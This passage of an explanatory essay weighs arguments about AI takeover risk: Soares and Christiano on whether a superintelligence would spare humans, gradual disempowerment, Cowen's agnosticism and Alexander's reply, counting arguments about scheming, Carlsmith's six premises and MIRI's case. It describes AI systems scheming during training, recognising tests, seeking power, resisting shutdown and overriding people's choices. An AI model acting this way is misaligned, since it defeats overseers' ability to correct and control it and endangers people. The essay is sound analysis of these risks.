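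Soares and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether such a reason is likely to exist. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thought most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of what they have, or about $100 a year for the whole world, on many things that benefit them very little, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against people would therefore matter more than the resources.

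Suppose a superintelligence values human survival at a millionth of everything it could otherwise have. It would give up less than a thousandth of that millionth by leaving the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth, so it would leave it. During a struggle, it could have to give up far more to keep people alive. If two AI systems are at war and sparing people's food supply would lower one side's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, that side would give up a tenth of everything it hopes to gain by sparing it. A preference worth a millionth would then be too weak to affect its decision.

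Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%. He considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely cause. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people because it had no other way to win, and some systems might have goals incompatible with human survival. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill people simply because it was indifferent and wanted their resources.

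Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He was less worried about long wars because he expected one system to win quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to people. His main doubt was whether this would help actual people, since a system that likes having humans around might prefer to build an improved version of them instead. He thought that getting an AI to care about people even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

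In a later exchange, Christiano pointed out that humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thought this made it hard to be very confident that an AI would not care at all. Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, and most of them would not leave people alive and well. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes and let all but the most careful ruin themselves.

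Christiano's evidence is a single case, humanity, and people have also driven many species to extinction. But Soares cites no observed intelligent agent that cares about nothing weaker than itself. They disagree mostly about how an AI would acquire its preferences, and today's AI systems are better evidence about that than analogies to gorillas or billionaires.

### Care

A superintelligence that cared a great deal about people would keep them alive even if it gained nothing from trading with them and keeping them alive took many resources. Some people expect a superintelligence to discover what is morally right and then do it. Bales and colleagues summarise a version of this argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021). Müller and Cannon accept that a system that is very good at reaching goals could have any goal. But they think that only a system able to reflect on its goals and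 change them could threaten humanity, and that such a system would aim for rationally and ethically consistent goals.

Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. If people can combine general intelligence with dangerous goals, an AI might too. It might also know what is right and not care, as people sometimes do when they keep a habit they believe is wrong. And if the right thing were to create as much happiness as possible, even a perfectly moral machine might replace people with digital minds that were happier and used less energy.

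More people expect an AI to learn to care about humans through training. AI companies reward their models for being helpful and considerate, and the models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain what they value, so they can pick up the idea of kindness from us. Yet a system may learn the wrong goal, like the robot that preferred red floors. Bales and colleagues describe a real experiment in which a system learned to collect shields against virtual monsters and kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

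Small differences of this kind may not always be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares them with the mistakes of image-recognition models. Slight changes to a picture that would not fool a person can fool such a model, but the model may still be reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives could similarly be reliable enough at refusing to take control. But Carlsmith thinks depending on this would be extremely dangerous with systems smarter than people.

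At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that a baby and its mother were the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He therefore wanted developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, though he admitted that he did not know how. He expected that most AIs with these instincts would not want to get rid of them, because they would not want people to die.

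That expectation relies on one of Bostrom's convergent means, that agents try to keep their present goals. This tendency would protect a good goal, though people usually treat it as a danger because it would also make a bad goal hard to correct. The bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow describes gives the claim some support. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes it, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a caring AI could stop caring without making a mistake in its reasoning. It might still have a reason to keep caring, just as a mother would refuse a pill that would make her forget her children because she wants them to be safe tomorrow as well.

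Comparing a superintelligence to a mother has a more basic weakness. Evolution gave mothers strong reasons to care for their children, who carry their genes, but nothing similar connects a machine to its makers. A baby also has only limited control over its mother. Its crying gets it fed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and she takes its wishes seriously only when she thinks they are good for it. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

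### Comfort without control

Hinton's proposal could therefore lead to a benevolent manager, a system that keeps people healthy, safe and well fed but makes every important decision for them. It might run the economy, the courts and the hospitals, while people could still choose their hobbies and vote on the design of local parks. Even if disease, poverty and war were gone and people enjoyed their lives, the outcome would still count as catastrophic if they could never regain control of the important decisions.

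Whether the arrangement is permanent depends on what the system cares about. If it cares only about people's health and happiness, it has a reason to stop them from making bad decisions, and it will probably consider many of their decisions bad. If it also cares about their freedom to govern themselves, it might advise them and then accept a choice it considers wrong. The two systems could behave almost identically until people wanted something that was bad for them.

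People could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, this need disappears, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

A government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 30% of its revenue if a strike cuts wages in half, so it has to listen to the strikers. If machines later do most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 5% of revenue, the government loses only 2.5% from the same strike. Amodei worries similarly about citizens whose work governments no longer need.

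Each step in replacing people with AI can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that uses faster and cheaper AI. A government that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. The problems reinforce each other, because people with less economic power find it harder to get laws that protect them, and weaker laws speed up their replacement. This could arise even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning each system with its owner would not solve the problem.

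Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions over to AI disempowers people permanently only if they can no longer realistically regain control by overruling the machines, replacing them or changing the arrangement through their institutions. They also note that this could happen while people remained prosperous, which might make it harder to notice. AI systems could help, for example by warning people what they were about to lose, but only if people asked for such warnings and acted on them.

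### Ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways that they call "survival stories". In the first, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the second, governments ban the research that would make AI that powerful. In the third, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity.

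A superintelligence might keep humans alive because it benefits from trading with them, cares about them slightly, or cares about them deeply. These reasons offer very different amounts of safety. A superintelligence that keeps people alive because they are useful might stop when they no longer are, while one that cares about them would not have that reason to stop. In any of these cases, the survivors could govern themselves or be managed by the superintelligence.

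The table lists each prediction's assumptions and the evidence researchers could look for. Tests of today's systems are relevant to all of these predictions, but only to the extent that a system behaves the same way when it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

| Relation to people | What it assumes | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing power | The agent has goals that control over people would serve, and it thinks the attempt is worth the risk | Systems seek extra access or resist shutdown across many different tasks | Capable systems accept limits and shutdown even when this makes them fail at a task |
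| Indifference | The agent gives no weight to human survival and can use what people need | Systems ignore any harm that their training did not penalise | Systems avoid new kinds of harm without special training |
| Exchange | The agent wants something that people supply more cheaply than machines, or it respects what people own | People keep well-paid work as AI improves | Wages fall below the cost of living in jobs that AI can do |
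| Slight concern | The agent has a weak preference for the survival of actual people, and sparing them stays cheap | Systems give up a little success to protect weaker parties in unfamiliar situations | This concern disappears when systems compete with each other |
| Care | The agent strongly values people's welfare and their freedom to decide, and goes on doing so | Considerate behaviour survives further training and large gains in ability | Small changes in training remove it |
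| Benevolent management | The agent values people's welfare but not their freedom to decide | Systems override harmless choices for the user's own good | Systems give advice and then accept choices they consider mistaken |
| Gradual disempowerment | No particular goal; each system may simply obey its owner | Governments and companies depend less on workers and voters, and people cannot reverse automated decisions | People regularly take back authority they had given to machines |

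## Whether ignorance justifies a low probability

Nobody yet knows which of these predictions about a superintelligence's behaviour is right. Some writers find this reassuring, arguing that if nobody can foresee the future, human extinction is only one remote possibility among many.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) gave a well-known version of this argument in a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He pointed out that nobody had any real idea what changes printing would bring when it began, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but can't forecast the later ones at all.

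He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" rather than trying to refute the people who predict extinction. He holds that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", so extinction through AI is a distant possibility, like every other future someone might imagine.

Cowen also thinks that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, because destroying things is easier than creating them. A story about disaster is therefore short and clear, while it is hard to describe in advance how a whole society would adapt. Someone in 1450 might have imagined printed pamphlets starting a religious war, but probably would not have imagined scientific journals.

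Cowen's last argument was that a society that rejected AI would still face great uncertainty, and might get nothing in return. Most Americans alive today grew up with American dominance and without truly radical technological change, and he expected at least the second of these conditions to end soon. He concluded that people should "take the plunge" while supporting work on alignment, some of which he has funded.

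This point is about what to do. It doesn't change how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence, but it does affect what to compare that risk with. In an earlier example, a person thought catastrophe was 20% likely with superintelligence and 2% likely without it, so building it would add 18 percentage points of risk. Cowen could reply that the 2% should be higher, since he expects AI to help with other threats to humanity.

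Cowen is not agnostic when he writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-term forecast. He could defend this forecast by pointing to earlier technologies, but he would then be relying on past cases rather than on ignorance.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised Cowen's argument as "We have literally no idea how it could go", and therefore "it'll be fine". Cowen never put it so crudely, and he expected a great deal of disruption. But he did use uncertainty to reach a low probability of extinction, and Alexander attacks that step. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive.

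Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what will happen, but few people would conclude that the ship is harmless. He then considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill off humanity, and that people should keep this low base rate until they have strong evidence against it. But no alien ship has come before, so there is no obvious base rate for how often one would kill off humanity. Alexander thinks the same is true of AI smarter than humans, and that anyone who proposes a base rate has to argue for it.

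Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander lists things the aliens might want to do, such as study people, convert them to a religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. By this reasoning, adding another hundred harmless possibilities to the list would halve the estimated chance of extinction.

Finally, Cowen might mean that a danger's probability counts as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this with the start of the COVID pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus could spread between people.

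### Single stories and whole classes of stories

Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely. Suppose someone writes down 1,000 detailed futures that do not overlap and that together cover everything that could happen, and suppose each has a probability of 0.1%. If 300 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is

300 × 0.001 = 0.30.

If another 150 end in utopia, the probability of utopia is 15%. A reader could rightly call every story on the list improbable and still face a 30% chance of extinction.

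If only three stories end in extinction, the same calculation gives 0.3%. To estimate the probability, we have to find out how many stories end in extinction and how many don't, and knowing that every story is improbable doesn't help us do that.

People can make the same mistake with hopeful stories. In *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), James Pethokoukis suggests that readers may reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if it depends on one absurd premise. He was writing about *AI 2040*, in which the economy grows by an average of 100% a year for several years while employment falls to 12%. He may be right about that scenario, but rejecting it would not rule out a slower path to great wealth. Pethokoukis himself thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

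People can also add up small probabilities too readily. A reader of the blog post *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* comments that his low estimate is a sum over several scenarios, such as one where training gives a powerful system the wrong goal and another where someone builds a destructive system on purpose. He wonders whether he has evidence for each scenario or is only reluctant to call anything impossible. Someone who assigns 0.1% to each of 200 scenarios just to be safe arrives at a total of 20% without a reason for any of the individual estimates.

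The post itself defends very low probabilities. The chance that 20 fair coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins, less than one in a trillion. The post argues that large systems often behave this way, so people need not give an unprecedented disaster a probability as high as 1%.

The chance that 40 fair coins all land heads is tiny because the tosses are independent. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has replaced all 40 with two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is about 1%. Similarly, many separate defences would have to fail before humanity died out, but whatever allowed a superintelligence to overcome one might allow it to overcome them all. To judge whether it could, people would need to know about the system as well as the number of defences.

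The person doing the calculation may also be wrong. Suppose she is 95% sure of a model that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a trillion, and she would put it at 10% if the model were wrong. Her overall probability is then about 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. According to the post, critics who raise this kind of objection need contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That demand is reasonable when a model has passed many tests, but nobody has tested a model of what superintelligence would do.

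### The principle of indifference

Someone with no evidence might try to get a probability from the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. For example, if a 500-page book contains one misprint, it seems reasonable to give each page a 1 in 500 chance of containing it.

Applying the principle requires a *partition*, a division of all possible outcomes into cases that do not overlap. The table shows the probability of extinction that the principle gives under four partitions.

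| Cases treated as equally likely | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival under the control of machines; survival in freedom | 1/3 |
| Extinction; 99 different ways of surviving | 1/100 |
| Every possible number of survivors from zero to eight billion | About 1 in 8 billion |

The principle includes no rule for choosing among these partitions. The same problem arises with good outcomes. Dividing the future into "utopia" and "no utopia" gives utopia a probability of 1/2, and someone who accepted both this and the first row of the table would have to give every future in between a probability of zero.

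Most people would partition the misprint's possible locations by page rather than by chapter because they know that pages hold roughly equal amounts of text, while chapters may not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar point about dice, which land on each side equally often because manufacturers design them to.

Alexander also runs into this problem. He ends his reply by claiming that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", whose words mean nothing. Suppose a person gives 50% to "bloxors are greeblic" and 50% to "bloxors are large". She is just as ignorant about whether they are both, so Alexander's rule gives that 50% too. But all three probabilities can be right only if she is certain that bloxors are large if they are greeblic, and she has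 no reason to believe that.

Alexander rejected the 1% estimate for the starship because the hundred scenarios were not equally specific or likely. The same objection applies to a list of two scenarios. His own 33% estimate does not depend on the 50% rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length. His request that anyone with an estimate other than 50% present a specific case is easier to defend, but an estimate of 50% needs one too.

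Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible does not always help either. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

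If one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, the chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3. One could instead pick the chord's midpoint, since the chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. If one picks the midpoint's distance from the centre at random, the chance is 1/2. If one picks the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the chance is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. Each method treats infinitely many cases as equally likely, and each seems reasonable. The question has no single answer until someone says how the chord is drawn.

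### Counting arguments for catastrophe

Some arguments for a high probability of catastrophe have the same weakness as the low estimates. In a *counting argument*, one kind of case is judged more likely than another because many more cases of that kind are possible. Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that most possible goals are bad for humans, so a superintelligence will probably have one of those goals.

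In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges finds this reasoning at the core of MIRI's position. Yudkowsky has emphasised how many different minds a trillion bits could specify, and MIRI has called a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges compares this with a creationist argument. Very few possible proteins do anything useful, so creationists conclude that evolution could never have found the ones that do. But evolution keeps what works and modifies it, and AI developers likewise start from existing systems and text that people wrote.

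The number of possible minds supports the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't show which of these minds developers will build. MIRI also has arguments that don't depend on counting, such as Soares's argument about resources, but that argument assumes an AI that is already indifferent to people.

Belrose and Pope criticise a counting argument that Carlsmith had set out in a report. It concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own later. On this argument, many different goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

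Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 examples. A huge number of functions fit all 992 examples but differ on the other pairs. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining sums right. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

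Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so it must favour some networks over others, which a simple count of functions doesn't account for.

Several commenters under the essay reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so someone who counts settings would expect a network to learn a simple rule such as addition. One defender adds that AI systems with human values would still be rare under any reasonable way of counting.

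Another commenter doubts that this is still a counting argument. If a biased coin lands on heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands on heads about 60% of the time. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, the number of possibilities matters little. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives an example from biology. Among all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would give it legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution often favoured legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to make training favour harmless goals in the same way.

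A better reply to Belrose and Pope is that their evidence comes from mistakes that tests can reveal. A network that has not learned to add gives wrong sums, whereas a capable schemer would give the right answers in tests to avoid correction. Its good results would then be weak evidence about its goal. This reply applies only to systems that can plan such a deception. Even then, it weakens the evidence that training produces good goals but does not show that training produces bad ones.

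In simpler systems, wrong goals are easier to see and sometimes easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The program learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training levels solved the problem.

Belrose and Pope conclude from the failure of the counting argument that we should assign a very low probability, perhaps 0.1% or less, to scheming emerging spontaneously. But refuting an argument for a high probability does not by itself establish a low one. The 0.1% figure therefore depends on their positive reasons, which they describe only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in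 response to a subtle cue. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorem about power-seeking, also thinks the counting arguments provide roughly no evidence for scheming, but he says this is not an argument that alignment is easy. When readers objected that "no evidence" was too strong, Belrose replied that the phrase is fair when the amount of evidence is negligible.

Counting possible outcomes is equally poor evidence that utopia is improbable. Most conceivable ways of organising a society would leave it with disease, poverty or war, but people do not choose institutions at random.

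### Competing reference classes

People can estimate the probability of a new event from its frequency in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Alexander shows that this method can easily produce opposite answers. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent human species has also followed an earlier one about a dozen times, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. He reports that LessWrong users call this kind of argument "reference class tennis".

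Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to avoid estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. If an event happened k times in n cases, the rule gives it a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) in the next case. That is about 1% (1/102) for the inventions and about 93% (13/14) for the species. The rule itself applies the principle of indifference, because it starts from the assumption that every possible frequency is equally likely.

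Neither past inventions nor earlier human species are a good reference class for superintelligence. Printing presses did not pursue goals or resist being switched off, and a superintelligence might do both. The record of inventions would also contain no human extinctions however dangerous inventions were, because no one would be left to record one. An older human species may have gradually evolved into a newer one without being killed off. The Neanderthals did disappear after modern humans arrived, but many people alive today carry some of their DNA. Earlier species also did not design or train their successors.

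A person might give weight to both classes. If she thinks AI is 90% likely to resemble past inventions and 10% likely to resemble a successor species, the two figures above give a risk of about 10%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the risk is 47%. Her estimate depends almost entirely on the weights, and she can choose them only by asking how much a superintelligence would act on goals of its own. Dean Ball, in *2023* (2026), recalls asking himself whether AI was something new or fitted the pattern of earlier technologies. A list of earlier technologies cannot answer this, because the question is whether AI belongs on the list. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for an AI catastrophe.

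*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* uses another reference class, scientific and industrial revolutions. According to the post, each reached diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence. If this class is a good one, it makes superintelligence less likely to arrive, but it is not evidence about what would follow if someone built one anyway.

Collins and Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, compare accurate and inaccurate past predictions of doom and conclude that fears about AI may be misplaced. A New York Times essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* (2026) summarises in Romanian, places recent warnings from AI researchers in a series of alarms, including those about climate change, COVID and falling birth rates, but acknowledges that some will prove more far-sighted than others.

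A long record of false alarms is a reason to trust the people who raise them less, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner learns little from the next alarm, but the house is no less likely to burn down. The record is also bound to show that every past prediction of human extinction was false, since nobody would be alive to read it otherwise. Less extreme warnings are a better test, and their record is mixed. Some were right, including those in early 2020 that the coronavirus would spread around the world.

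This class also contains failed promises. Freddie deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026) compares current predictions about AI with the wild claims that respected scientists made about the Human Genome Project. If that record counts against a forecast of extinction, it should count at least as much against a forecast that AI will soon cure most diseases, which is much closer to what people promised from the genome.

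### The burden of proof

deBoer takes extreme claims about AI seriously only if someone can show him the effects now. His rule is "prove, don't predict". Cowen asks for less. In an interview for EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. More recently, according to Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (2026), he has asked them why they don't bet against the stock market.

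A burden of proof determines who has to present evidence and what happens if they fail to. It does not set a probability. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit him, because criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution. Drug regulators put the burden on the company, which has to show that a new drug is safe. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes Cowen as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but someone who gives that outcome a probability of 30% could say the same.

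deBoer's rule also excludes more than he wants. He calls current predictions about AI "very unlikely to come true", which is itself a prediction about the future. Someone who accepted only what AI has already done could not predict extinction or a cure for cancer, and could not predict that life will go on much as before either.

It is more useful to demand claims that evidence could count against. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for not setting out its premises clearly or offering a theory that data could refute. One premise readers could check is that current training methods produce preferences very different from human ones. Cowen's forecast that the good will outweigh the bad also needs premises that readers could check.

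### Vivid stories

Cowen's warning about stories of disaster has some experimental support. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The added detail made the story easier to believe, and the second group gave higher probabilities, even though a suspension that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

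A reader who finds a detailed account of an AI takeover convincing may be convinced because of the detail. If the plot has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole plot has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. But a takeover could also happen in other ways, so its probability could be higher or lower than the reader's first impression. A vivid account of the end of disease can mislead in the same way, and a patient who hopes for a cure has an extra motive to believe it.

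Cowen's doubts are thus a good reason to distrust any single story and to ask for positive arguments before accepting a high probability of extinction, but they don't justify a low one. People who have no idea what a superintelligence would do have no grounds for assigning 1% or 90% to any outcome, whether catastrophe or utopia. To defend either number, they have to say something about how developers would build the system, what goals it would have and what could stop it.

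## Estimates built from stated premises

A few writers have given their reasons in enough detail for readers to check each one, but their conclusions differ widely. Some expect building superintelligence to cause human extinction, while others expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. On this route, people lose control of AI systems, which take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. An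 APS system need not be a superintelligence, because it could be worse than people at many things.

The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming the premises above it are true, and a reason the premise might be false.

| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress more slowly than he expects |
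| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove the tendency, or testing may reveal it |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Smaller failures would warn people first |
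| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain even a very costly failure |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith included the last premise because he was asking about the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and someone might think that a world run by AI would fulfil it. By the definition used so far, a permanent loss of control is already catastrophic, so the first five premises are enough and the figure is 5.4%.

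In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without publishing new probabilities for the premises. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, who were unusually concerned about it.

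Events since 2021 have made the first two premises much more likely. AI systems now produce original mathematics, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face made and carried out plans together. These systems may not have met every part of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, but it would be surprising if nobody could build one in the 44 years left before 2070. Companies already compete to sell agents that plan and act on their own. Raising both premises to 95% brings the total to 8.9%. Even if both were certain, the total would be only 9.9%, so an estimate well above 10% requires a higher probability for at least one of the later premises.

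The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Researchers have learned to correct some known failures, but emergent misalignment surprised experts. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but it is less likely to do so if models recognise the tests. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra bears on both halves of the premise, because the model was hard to keep within its authority, but OpenAI did not find it attractive enough to release anyway.

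No AI failure so far has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures to come first, and the attack on Hugging Face was one. Whether such failures lower the risk depends on how people respond to them. OpenAI changed its own practices, but industry-wide rules in the United States are still voluntary.

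### The case for near-certain catastrophe

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. The argument consists of four claims: that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

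MIRI supports the first claim with the example of the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one to the best players. MIRI also argues that computers have more room to grow than brains do. A transistor switches at least ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow that way, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

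Yudkowsky and Soares extended the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim to know that a superintelligence would kill people, but not how. There is nothing wrong in principle with this form of Vingean uncertainty. A person can know that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt without being able to trace the path of each molecule.

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can confidently forecast the outcome without knowing what a superintelligence would want, as long as they know what it would not want. Their argument assumes that only a few goals leave room for living people and that training almost never produces one of them. If both premises hold, a superintelligence will almost certainly use the resources people need, whatever else it does (this is instrumental convergence again).

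The estimate then depends on this premise about training. Training rewards behaviour, and, as with the robot and the red floors, more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and left people with a liking for sweetness. People now satisfy that liking with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. An AI trained to please people might similarly come to want something that accompanied pleasing them during training but that it could later get without them.

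The analogy with evolution leaves out much of what developers can do. Natural selection worked only through how many descendants survived and could not correct an individual's desires. Developers can directly reward the behaviour they want, examine a model for problems and retrain it. Carlsmith also expects people to have this kind of influence, although he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution also offers a more encouraging example, since most parents still love their children in cities that are nothing like the places where that love evolved. A goal can survive a large change in circumstances even if a crude process produced it, and if Christiano is right, an AI would need only a slight concern for people to keep them alive.

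Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can correct a system only while they are stronger than it is. Developers would get no second attempt with the first system capable of taking over, so success with weaker systems helps only if it transfers to that one. The disagreement is therefore about whether good behaviour learned below that level of ability would persist above it. Neither side can test this directly, and today's models provide evidence for both sides.

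Uncertainty about this one premise is enough to rule out near-certainty about the conclusion. If a person gives each of MIRI's four claims a probability of 95%, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.95^4, or 81%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she would have to be almost 99% sure of each claim. If she is only 60% sure that training would produce the wrong goals, and keeps the rest at 95%, the probability falls to 51%, which is still an enormous risk. These probabilities apply only if someone builds superintelligence by current methods, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive response by governments could prevent that.

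### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades, and they think people will stay in control of it. Unlike Cowen's, their reasons do not depend on how little anyone knows.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slow because a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate four of them. Researchers develop language models, a company turns one into a code editor, individuals use it to make simple apps, and only then might software adapt to each person's needs. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a more capable model removes few of the obstacles in the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of air traffic control, which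 still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far exceed human skill at most practical tasks. Computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and they think good teams are already close to that limit.

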